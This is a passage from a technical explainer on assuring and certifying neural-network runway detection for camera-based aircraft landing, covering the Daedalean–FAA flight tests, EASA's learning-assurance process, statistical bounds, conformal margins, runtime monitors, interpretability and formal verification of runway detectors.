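The most detailed public study of such a system is *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). The FAA paid for the study and released it in May 2022, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. However, its favourable judgements are the developer's own, since the authors worked for Daedalean, the Swiss company that built the system, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

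### From a runway image to a position

Suppose an aircraft is lined up with a runway of width *W*, at distance *D* from the near end (the threshold) and at height *h* above it. In a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels, the threshold appears *w* = *fW*/*D* pixels wide and lies *y* = *fh*/*D* pixels below the horizon. Solving for the unknowns gives

*D* = *fW*/*w* and *h* = *Wy*/*w*

The table applies this to a 30 m wide runway, an aircraft descending at 3 degrees towards the threshold, and the example camera used earlier for detecting aircraft, which has a focal length of 2,319 pixels.

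| | At 3 km | At 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| True height | 157 m | 26 m |
| Width of the runway in the image | 23 pixels | 139 pixels |
| Distance error if the width is wrong by one pixel | About 130 m | 3.6 m |
| Height error if the width is wrong by one pixel | 7 m | 0.2 m |
| Height error if the drop below the horizon is wrong by one pixel | 1.3 m | 0.2 m |

The distance error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 36 times larger at six times the distance. An error in the measured runway width, or in the width stored in the database, changes the estimated distance and height in the same proportion. The estimated angle of descent is therefore still correct, even though the distance is wrong.

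A full pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so six independent measurements are needed from the image. The network built by Balduzzi and colleagues estimates the point where the runway's two sidelines would meet if extended (two coordinates), three angles that describe the lines, and the distance in the image from that point to the threshold. They decided against relying on the runway's four corners, which would give eight numbers, because trees can hide a corner and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in height.

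### How Daedalean's system works

The system gives guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, or about 3.7 km to 560 m. Its operational design domain covers hard-surface runways in daylight, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 km. Within those limits it repeats the following cycle:

1. A forward-looking camera takes six 12-megapixel images per second.
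2. A first network, the detector, finds runways in the image, and a conventional tracker follows them from one image to the next.
3. The pilot or the flight plan selects one runway. The system cuts out the area around it and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
4. A second network, the extractor, estimates the six measurements and how uncertain each one is. It consists of four separately trained copies, and disagreement between them raises the stated uncertainty.
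5. Conventional software looks up the runway's width and calculates the pose.
6. A Kalman filter smooths the result over time.

Resizing limits the precision close to the runway. If the system triples each side of the detector's box before cutting it out, the example runway at 500 m shrinks from 139 pixels across in the original image to about 43 of the 128 pixels in the resized one. Each pixel then covers about three original pixels, so the distance error rises from 3.6 m to about 12 m.

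The learned part outputs only the six measurements, so anyone can check it by eye on the cockpit display, which draws the estimated runway outline over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline fits and the database is correct, the pose must be right, whatever happened inside the network. This is an advantage over a network that outputs a height directly. But nobody can see a one-pixel misfit on a cockpit display, and at 3 km it may mean an error of 130 m. The check is also unavailable in the second use that the company considered, an aircraft with no pilot.

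The pose changes smoothly as the aircraft moves, but the choice of runway changes abruptly. Vero Beach in Florida has two parallel runways, 23 m and 32 m wide. If a system measured the wide runway but looked up the width of the narrow one, it would calculate a distance of 2.2 km when the true distance was 3 km.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing made two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast, with FAA staff on board. A human pilot flew the aircraft while the system displayed its guidance. The flights included 18 test approaches, plus a landing at Melbourne at the end of each flight.

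| Runway | In the training data? | Approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | Yes, 25 approaches | 4 | Good guidance, brief losses during deliberately sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | No | 4 | Good on two, no guidance on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | No | 3 | Good, despite glare |
| Sebastian 23 | Yes, 2 approaches | 7 | Guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |

In the two failures at Vero Beach, the parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was too high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe response if a pilot is flying. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The system lost track of the runway during sharp turns because the test computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

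On the first approach, the system's glide-slope reading stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. This comparison has limited value because the team assumed that GPS could be wrong by 10 m. The system measures the slope from a point 1 km beyond the threshold, so a 10 m error corresponds to about 0.12 degrees at the start of the guidance and nearly 0.4 degrees at the end. Near the runway, where accuracy matters most, the possible GPS error was therefore at least as large as the difference being measured. At Vero Beach 12R, the system underestimated distance and height but got the slope right, and the team traced the errors to a wrong runway width in the database.

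Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures, but they also report that the FAA's pilots said the system did not detect a runway in the evening that they could see themselves. This seems to conflict with the seven approaches at Sebastian, where the system always engaged more than a nautical mile out. The pilots may have meant the last landing at Melbourne, when it never engaged. By then it was too dark for the system's stated conditions, and the camera's short exposure made its images darker than the view from the cockpit.

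### The W-shaped process

The aviation industry often draws conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements down to code on the left and the tests from code up to the whole system on the right. Daedalean and EASA adapted the V for learned components in two joint reports, from March 2020 and May 2021. Their version of learning assurance puts the training and checking of the network in the middle, which turns the V into a W. Daedalean says the reports partly led to EASA's first guidance on machine learning, and Avionics News (2023) reports that the guidance requires developers to follow the W.

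The work specific to learning has seven steps:

1. **Data management.** Turn the operating conditions into requirements for the images, then collect, label and check them.
2. **Learning process management.** Choose the kinds of network, the error measures and the target values before training begins.
3. **Model training.** Train candidate networks and compare them on the validation data.
4. **Learning process verification.** Run the chosen network on test data that its developers have never used, and study its errors.
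5. **Model implementation.** Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. **Inference model verification.** Repeat the tests on the converted network, because the conversion can change its outputs, and check its speed and memory use.
7. **Independent data and learning verification.** Confirm that nobody used the test data for training and that the data really cover the required conditions.

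For the first step, Daedalean wrote requirements such as a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles and limits on the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image. It used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. People labelled the real images by hand at about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in all. The developers then inspected a random sample of each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it themselves. Random changes to brightness, rotation and viewpoint expanded the training set to about 100 million images.

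Balduzzi and colleagues use the detector to illustrate the training step. The first network overfitted the training data, so its error fell on that data but rose on the validation data. A simpler network trained on more varied images generalised better but was inaccurate on both sets. Two more rounds of adjustment reduced both errors.

The project could not complete the fourth step. Daedalean used the validation data instead of collecting a test set, because of the cost and because the system was still being designed. Those data had already influenced the choice of network, so the results probably overstate its performance. They still show a serious weakness. The next table gives the extractor's errors in the "left-right angle", apparently the angle between the two sidelines, at one stage of training. If the network estimates its uncertainty correctly, about 68% of errors should fall within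 one standard deviation.

| Validation images | Median error | 95% of errors are below | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.1° | 1.0° | 87% |
| Random images from the training flights | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| New approaches, Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
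| Runways absent from training | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

On new runways the network was less accurate and overconfident. The example runway's sidelines meet at an angle of about 11 degrees when the aircraft is 157 m up, so an error of 1.7 degrees shifts the calculated height by 20 to 30 m, before any smoothing. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways, and that its performance on new ones needs more work.

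The researchers also tested which parts of the image the network uses by blurring one small square at a time and measuring how far the calculated pose moved. The pose depended mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. This kind of test could expose a network that recognises an airport by its hangars. It is also the closest the study comes to showing that the network does nothing unintended. Where DO-178C requires structural coverage, the researchers would add a check that the test images cover the operating conditions. That check supports the claim that the network works in those conditions, but it cannot reveal an unwanted response to a pattern that no test image contains.

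Several other parts of the evidence were missing. The flight computer and its software did not meet aviation standards, and the monitor for out-of-distribution inputs was switched off because it was unfinished. The study did not cover guidance below 0.3 nautical miles, where the aircraft lands. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their work as an overview of a complete analysis, not a full certification exercise.

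### What a generalisation bound promises

The W-shaped process is supposed to end in a guarantee about images that the network has never seen. Its mathematical form is a generalisation bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data exceeds the measured error by less than ε. A simple version applies when each image counts as either a success or a failure. For *n* independent images and a choice among *M* networks, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

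ε = √(ln(*M*/δ) / 2*n*)

Suppose a finished network fails on 1% of 2,000 fresh test images. With *M* = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.7 percentage points, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3.7%. If the developer had used the same images to pick the best of 100 networks, ε would rise to 4.4 points, because one of the 100 may have done well by luck. This is why the W-shaped process keeps the test data away from the developers.

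The formula is useless for data that the network trained on. Each copy of Daedalean's extractor has about 2.25 million parameters of 32 bits each, so training in effect chooses among 2^72,000,000 possible networks. With 200,000 images, ε then comes to more than 1,000 percentage points. Much tighter bounds exist for this situation, but a separate test set avoids the problem.

More test images reduce ε slowly. It is still 0.27 points with 200,000 images, and reducing it to 0.01 points would take 150 million. But if the network fails on none of the test images, the 3/*p* rule from the first section applies, and 30,000 images are enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

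All these figures assume that the test images are a random sample of the images the aircraft will encounter in service. Suppose the network fails on half of all images taken into a low sun and on 0.5% of the rest. If 1% of the test images face the sun, the measured failure rate is about 1%, and the bound on the true rate is 3.7%. An operator who flies mostly west in the evening might face the sun in 20% of images, and the failure rate would then be 10.4%. The bound is valid only for flights with the same mix of conditions as the test images. It also applies to the average over all images, so the failure rate at a particular runway could be higher.

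### Why an approach is not 540 separate tests

An approach in Daedalean's data lasts about 90 seconds and, at six images per second, produces 540 images. These show the same runway in the same light, so they are not 540 independent samples. The 200,000 real images amount to only about 370 approaches, and a validation set of 2,000 images from complete landings to about four. Four approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than 53% of approaches.

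The developer also cannot multiply error rates per image to get the risk during a landing, because the errors may not be independent. Glare, for example, can spoil a whole approach. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of two seconds of bad guidance, or 12 errors in a row, is 10⁻²⁴. If the errors all come from one approach in 100, the chance is one in 100.

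Smoothing is similarly limited when errors persist from one image to the next. If each image gives a height error of about 7 m, and the errors are independent, averaging nine seconds of images (54 of them) reduces the error to about 1 m. If each error persists for three seconds, the average contains only three independent values, and the error is still about 4 m. If the error comes from a wrong width in the database, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. A standard Kalman filter assumes independent errors, so it can underestimate its own error when they aren't. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore estimate how long the extractor's errors persist as part of their safety assessment.

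The developer should count approaches to support a safety claim and runways to support a claim about new airports. Daedalean had data from 14 airports, which may explain the poor results at unfamiliar ones.

### Airbus and the problem of new runways

Airbus tried camera-based landing on an airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL). The Wayfinder team at Acubed, Airbus's technology division in Silicon Valley, worked on teaching the aircraft to find the runway. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes the aim as landing almost anywhere without requiring navigation equipment at every airport. Airbus finished ATTOL in June 2020, after more than 500 flights with an A350. Most of these collected video, and six tested automatic operation, with five take-offs and landings each. ATTOL demonstrated that the method can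 work but not how reliably, because even thirty landings without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

An airliner's system has to work at airports all over the world. Paul Smith, who directs flight tests at Acubed, described in a talk how his team set out to show that a sample of airports could represent all of them. In 81 flying days, the team flew a modified light twin-engined aircraft to 100 American airports, making at least four approaches at each, by day, at dusk and at night. They use the recordings to generate synthetic images, because nobody could photograph every runway in every condition that matters, such as when it is wet or in patchy cloud shadow. A hundred airports support a claim about new ones much better than 14 do. But they are all in one country, and the team chose them for their Airbus traffic, so they are not a random sample of the world's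 runways.

### Xwing's statistical argument

Xwing, a Californian company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, avoided the problem of new runways by restricting where the aircraft could fly. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes training the network on every runway the aircraft will use, including alternates for diversions, and calls this "healthy" overfitting. Memorising runways, normally a fault, becomes an advantage as long as the aircraft never has to land anywhere else and nobody repaints or rebuilds the runways.

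Their network finds the four runway corners, and conventional software calculates the pose and checks it against satellite navigation and, where available, the ILS. Because of these checks, they assign the detector level C and allow it one failure in 10,000 approaches. They treat the network as a black box and do not try to trace its training data to requirements. They think a certification team needs only the finished network and a set of test data that the developers have never seen. This approach needs much less documentation than Daedalean's process, which requires every image and training run to be traceable.

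Durand and colleagues estimate the failure rate with a method called Bayesian safety validation. It picks a combination of conditions, such as distance and glide angle, runs the detector on a simulated image, and records success or failure. After each test, it fits a smooth map of where failures are likely to the results so far and uses the map to choose the next test. At the end, it weights each region of the map by how often flights pass through it. This needs far fewer simulations than random sampling, but a smooth map fitted to a few points could miss a narrow region of failure, like the centimetre-wide bands described earlier.

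In their example, the FAA and Daedalean stopped early, after 33 rounds, at an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, 58 times the limit. They did so to show what a developer could do next, such as improving the network or switching it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

The units also don't match. The requirement is one failure in 10,000 *approaches*, but the example draws a single distance and a single glide angle at random, so its result is closer to a failure rate per image. Under the example's assumed distribution of distances, a detector that always failed beyond 3.7 nautical miles and never failed closer in would have a failure rate of about 0.0058, even though it would fail on every approach that began further out. To get a rate per approach, the method would have to simulate whole approaches.

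Xwing, whose cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, might have been able to test the requirement directly. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 approaches takes 30,000 approaches without a failure. With cameras on every aircraft, the fleet would have flown that many in about a year and a half. Such a test is realistic at level C, but not at level A.

### Where the programmes stand

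None of the three efforts led to a publicly announced approval of the learned landing function. Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy business in 2024, a year after Durand and colleagues wrote that their method was supporting the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Destinus, a European maker of military drones, agreed to buy Daedalean in 2025. Airbus continued its camera work at Acubed after ATTOL ended.

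The FAA was still sponsoring basic research on the question in 2026. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to steer an aircraft onto the runway's centreline after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues assign the system level A for the sake of the research and warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems. It is therefore unlikely that any authority had approved a learned, camera-based landing function for a highly critical role by December 2026. Garmin's Autoland can already land a light aircraft without its pilot, but it does not use a learned component to do so.

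## Bounding and monitoring the errors of runway detectors

Researchers use runway detection as a shared test problem for methods of assuring learned components. A runway is a simple shape with known dimensions, and anyone can now download thousands of labelled runway images. Some methods bound the likely error in a network's output. Others try to recognise a bad output in flight so that the aircraft can switch to a safe alternative, such as a go-around.

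### LARD and the cone of approach positions

In 2023 a group that included Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus released LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a set of synthetic images made with Google Earth plus a smaller set of hand-labeled images from real landings. LARD covered only airports with one runway. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) extended it in *LARD 2.0* to 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of which have several runways. They placed a virtual camera at the same positions in three satellite-image services and two flight simulators, which gave about 110,000 usable images.

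The operational design domain includes a cone of positions from which an aircraft could reasonably be landing. In LARD 2.0, the cone runs from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold. The aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centreline and between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees above the runway, measured from a point 305 m past the threshold. The cone is about 630 m wide at 6,000 m, where heights range from about 200 to 570 m, and narrows to 29 m wide at 280 m. The domain also limits pitch, roll and yaw, and requires clear weather.

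In the training data, a runway counts as a target only if the aircraft is inside its cone, so moving the camera by a metre can turn a target into a runway the detector should ignore. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways whose cone contained the aircraft. It still reported 57% of the runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the cone. A second detector, trained to report those runways too, found 95% of them. They then devised a score that does not penalise a detector for reporting or ignoring these runways. This makes detectors easier to compare, but a landing system would still need another way to establish that the aircraft is inside the cone.

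The detector draws a box around each runway. Researchers score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, a ratio called intersection over union. They then calculate average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the runways and adds fewer false boxes. On airports it had never trained on, the first detector scored 0.97 when a match required a ratio of at least 0.5, and 0.81 when it required at least 0.75. Small runways probably explain much of the drop. At a distance of 6,000 m, a runway 45 m wide is about 7 pixels wide in a LARD 2.0 image, so a box that is one pixel too far to the side has a ratio of about 0.75.

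The labels also depend on a learned component. The public database of runway corners was often wrong by several metres, so Bougacha and colleagues trained a network on 500 hand-labelled images and used it to correct the coordinates. An error in that network would affect both the training and test labels. A developer seeking approval would therefore have to check a sample of the labels independently.

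### From simulated runways to real ones

A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. Google Earth, which combines satellite pictures with 3D models of buildings, gave the best single-source detector, and training on all five sources gave the best average performance. Since changing simulators can hurt a detector this much, moving from simulated images to real camera images could too.

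The published scores do not isolate that second gap. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, trained two detectors on the first LARD's synthetic images. Average precision was 99.5% and 99.0% on synthetic validation images, and 96.9% and 98.1% on a test set that mixed synthetic and real images. The mixture could hide a larger drop on the real images. If a tenth of the test images were real, a loss of 26 points on those would lower the overall score by roughly 2.6 points, which is the first detector's drop.

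*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) left out the real images because its detector had trained only on synthetic ones and would have needed adapting. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but the results apply only to simulated landings. A safety case would need separate results for real approaches, at airports and in conditions that the simulator did not cover.

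### A margin from past errors

A landing system usually crops the image to the detector's box, so a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can make the pose estimate inaccurate even if it overlaps most of the runway. When Zouzou and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it also contained the whole runway, the two detectors' scores fell from 97% and 98% to about 1%.

Conformal prediction works with any trained network and enlarges the predicted box by a margin calculated from past errors. The developer runs the network on calibration images that it wasn't trained on and measures how far the runway extends past each side of the predicted box. For example, a developer might have 39 calibration images and want at least 80% of the enlarged boxes to contain the runway. The developer then divides the permitted 20% failure rate equally among the four sides, allowing 5% for each.

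| Side of the box | Three largest errors in 39 images, in pixels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 14, 9, 7 | 9 |
| Right | 12, 8, 6 | 8 |
| Top | 6, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Bottom | 7, 5, 4 | 5 |

The margin for each side is the second-largest error. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 39, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2 in 40, or 5%, chance. The chance that at least one of the four sides has an error above its margin is therefore at most 20%. Adding the margins enlarges a predicted box of 60 by 40 pixels to 77 by 49.

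In general, for *n* calibration images and a permitted failure rate α, the margin on each side is the *k*-th smallest error, where

*k* = (1 − α/4)(*n* + 1), rounded up

Zouzou and colleagues set α to 0.3, for a target coverage of 70%. They tested two kinds of margin, a fixed number of pixels and a percentage of the box's size. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Coverage exceeded the target partly because the method adds up the four sides' failure rates as if no image failed on two sides at once. Each coverage figure probably comes from the roughly 460 images held back for this purpose. If so, chance alone could move each figure by about 2 points, and the differences between the versions mean little.

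A landing system could not use a box that cuts off the runway a quarter of the time. The formula allows a stricter target, but *k* cannot exceed *n*, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 39,999 calibration images. With exactly that number, the margin on each side equals the largest error on that side in any of the images. A large error in one image could therefore make the box so big that the runway fills only a small part of the crop, which makes the corners harder to locate.

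### What the coverage rate leaves out

Like the generalisation bound in the previous section, the guarantee holds on average over all images, so coverage of distant runways can be far below the target. A developer can calibrate separately for each distance range, but each range then needs its own calibration images, as does each kind of weather or light that might matter.

The ranking argument also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Images from a foggy evening are not exchangeable with a calibration set from clear days. Successive images from one approach are also not exchangeable with images from many different approaches, so here too the developer should count approaches rather than frames.

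Conformal prediction limits the error of a detector's box only when there is a box. Zouzou and colleagues calculate coverage over boxes that they could pair with a real runway, so a runway that the detector misses completely does not count as a failure. If a detector finds 95% of runways and 77% of its boxes contain the whole runway, the system gets a usable box in only about 73% of images.

### Corners that check one another

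A fixed margin treats a sharp image and a hazy one alike. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate its own error for each image. It finds the four runway corners in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and gives each coordinate a standard deviation σ. For a coordinate with error *e*, the usual loss function for this purpose is

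½(*e*/σ)² + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 when σ is 1 pixel, 1.2 when σ is 2, and 1.5 when σ is 4. The loss penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution, so training pushes σ towards the size of error that the network typically makes on similar images.

Three versions of the network had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, and all processed at least 30 images per second on a laptop. The stated uncertainties were close to the real errors but slightly too small, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, an interval meant to contain 95% of errors would contain about 90%.

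These results come from a random fifth of the LARD training images, so the same runways probably appeared in training and validation. Dario and colleagues avoided such a split because images of the same runway are too similar. Daedalean's network was also much more overconfident on new runways than on familiar ones, so the 20% correction may be too small at an airport that was not in the training data.

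A network can also be confident and badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. If it has more, it can test whether all the signals agree on one answer. Four runway corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over for checking:

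1. Find the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway would appear from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its stated uncertainty, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the sum *s* is too large.

If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of a sum larger than *s* is e^(−*s*/2). A limit of 13.8 therefore rejects one good image in 1,000. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the same limit rejects about one in 120, which is four or five images in a 90-second approach at six images per second.

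For an aircraft lined up with the runway, the two leftover pieces of information mean that the widths of the near and far ends must fit the runway's known length and that both ends must tilt by the same angle in the image. The next table gives the results for the example camera used earlier, 3 km from a runway 30 m wide and 1,800 m long, with an uncertainty of 1 pixel in each coordinate.

| What is wrong | Sum *s* | Chance of a larger sum without a fault | Result |
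|---|---|---|---|
| Far right corner is 8 pixels too far right | 28 | One in a million | Rejected |
| Far right corner is 3 pixels too far right | 3.9 | 14% | Accepted, with distance wrong by about 130 m and height by 11 m |
| Both far corners are 184 m too close | 0.15 | 93% | Accepted, with height wrong by about 13 m |
| All four corners are on a parallel runway of the same size | 0 | 100% | Accepted, with position wrong by the distance between the runways |

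The third row is based on a real error, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close in one image. The check rejected it, and when Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error across their validation images, the faulty cases were clearly separated from the good ones. In the example approach, however, the four corners would look nearly the same from a slightly lower aircraft with a slightly different pitch. The clear separation therefore probably depends on a more favourable view or smaller uncertainties. Comparing the calculated pitch with the aircraft's inertial sensors would make this error easier to detect.

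The last row shows a limit that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. The check weakens as the corners' errors become correlated, and it detects nothing if all the corners move together in a way that some pose can explain. It is good at finding one bad corner among three good ones, but another source, such as satellite navigation, is needed to confirm that the runway is the right one.

### Three kinds of monitor

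Geometry can check the corners, but the detector's box has no such redundancy. Dario and colleagues compared three monitors that decide whether to trust the detector on a given image:

- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone, using other sensors.
- An unusual-input monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
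- A model-scope monitor examines numbers inside the detector, just before its output. It rejects the image if they fall outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

The monitors' test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or added a false box, and a match required a ratio of at least 0.7. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images.

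| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they reject about half of the wrong images. But they also reject 41% of all images. This removes 9.7 percentage points of error, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the detector is only slightly more reliable on accepted images than on all images. Only the model-scope monitor clearly outperformed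 random rejection, removing almost twice as many errors at the same rejection rate.

The other two monitors are still useful. An operating-domain monitor enforces the conditions of the approval, whether or not the detector works outside them, and it uses conventional rules that engineers know how to verify. But passing all three monitors is weak evidence that the box is right.

The monitors differed more when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. The operating-domain monitor could not detect any of these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. For each of the other monitors, the next table gives the share of all images that the detector got wrong and the monitor still accepted.

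| Degradation | Detector wrong | Missed by unusual-input monitor | Missed by model-scope monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% | 0% |
| Strong brightening | 60.5% | 0% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 27.5% |

Under strong noise, the unusual-input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Even under light noise, it rejected almost all images, although the detector was right on two-thirds of them. It missed frosted-glass blur because the blur changed the four measured properties too little. The model-scope monitor did worst under strong noise, where the detector failed most often, possibly because noise disturbs both the detector's output and the internal numbers that the monitor relies on.

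Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. Rejecting an image is not always harmless, because a system that withdraws its guidance late in an approach forces a go-around. They scored each image separately, so their results do not show how the monitors would perform over a whole approach.

### Content and style inside a network

A model-scope monitor would be more convincing if engineers knew what the network's internal numbers meant. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to interpret these numbers in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Their network uses 256 patches with 384 numbers each, and it finds runway corners in LARD 2.0 images with a median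 error of 1.9 pixels on the test set.

They used an algorithm to find 512 patterns, called atoms, such that adding up eight of them approximately reproduces the numbers for any patch. They then measured how often each atom occurred in images from four of the LARD 2.0 sources. An atom that occurs in about 10% of patches from every source probably represents something the sources share, such as a runway edge. One that occurs in 30% of X-Plane patches and almost nowhere else probably represents the look of that simulator. They called the half of the atoms whose rates varied least between sources "content" and the other half "style".

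In the visual examples, content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while style atoms responded to textures and rendering faults, which fits their names. By the paper's measure of reliance, content atoms accounted for 82% of the total in the network's last stage.

They also built a monitor that adds up evidence from the atoms present in an image and rejects the image if too few of the useful ones appear. It needed only 34 atoms, 78% of them content. To test it, they mixed normal crops with crops that left out all four runway corners. Given a random image of each kind, the monitor scores the normal one higher 96% of the time.

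That figure overstates how well the method would work in flight. If the scores of both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 1% of good images catches only about 56% of the bad ones. The bad images were also fairly easy to recognise because the runway corners were missing. A harder test would include a taxiway that resembles a runway, worn markings, or a runway half covered by snow.

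Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as calling for monitoring of a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. They present their method as a first piece of evidence for monitoring the internal representation. A regulator could use it as supporting evidence, much like Daedalean's blurring test. A reviewer can look at the image patches and ask why a landing network responds to haze or to one simulator's grass, which accuracy figures would not show.

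The reliance measure is too weak to support a safety claim by itself. The same network trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, yet it placed 80% of its reliance on content, statistically the same as the better network's 82%, so the measure did not distinguish the two. The measure also splits the atoms in half, so 256 always count as content, however many actually represent runways. If all four image sources share a quirk such as clear skies, atoms that respond to it will also count as content, a problem Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

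The researchers also fitted the atoms to the test images, and the atoms leave up to a tenth of the variation in the network's numbers unexplained, which could hide an unwanted response. For stronger evidence, the developer would list the features that the network should use before training it. After training, the developer would remove the corresponding atoms one at a time, show that the output changes as expected, and repeat the test after every retraining.

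### Proofs about single images

Formal verification can establish what a network does on every input in a stated range, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) applied it to a network Boeing built to find 16 points on a runway. The network has about 2 million parameters and 1.6 million non-linear elements, compared with 300 non-linear elements in each ACAS Xu network. To keep the input manageable, Boeing's system shrinks camera images from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112.

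For 20 images, the researchers asked whether any change within a small range could move any of the 16 points. They allowed three hours for each question.

| Change to the image | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate noise in each pixel, up to 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
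| Separate noise in each pixel, up to 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Changes in brightness and contrast are easier to verify because one number describes the whole change, whereas noise can alter 12,544 pixels independently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. In that case, the successful noise proofs cover only changes far smaller than the camera can record, and even the larger range on which the verifier failed is only a quarter of a step. The counterexamples are more useful at this stage because they show that changes too small to see can move a point, a fault that a developer can try to fix before flight.

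Some of this fragility comes from how the system reads the network's output. For each point, the network produces a grid of scores, and the system picks the pixel with the highest score. When two pixels nearly tie, a tiny change makes the point jump. If the system shrinks the whole image without cropping it first, one pixel of the small image covers about 36 by 28 pixels of the original, so even a one-pixel jump can matter. The 2025 network of Valentin and colleagues instead uses the score-weighted average of all positions, so the point moves smoothly. But if the scores form two equal peaks on parallel runways, the average falls between the runways.

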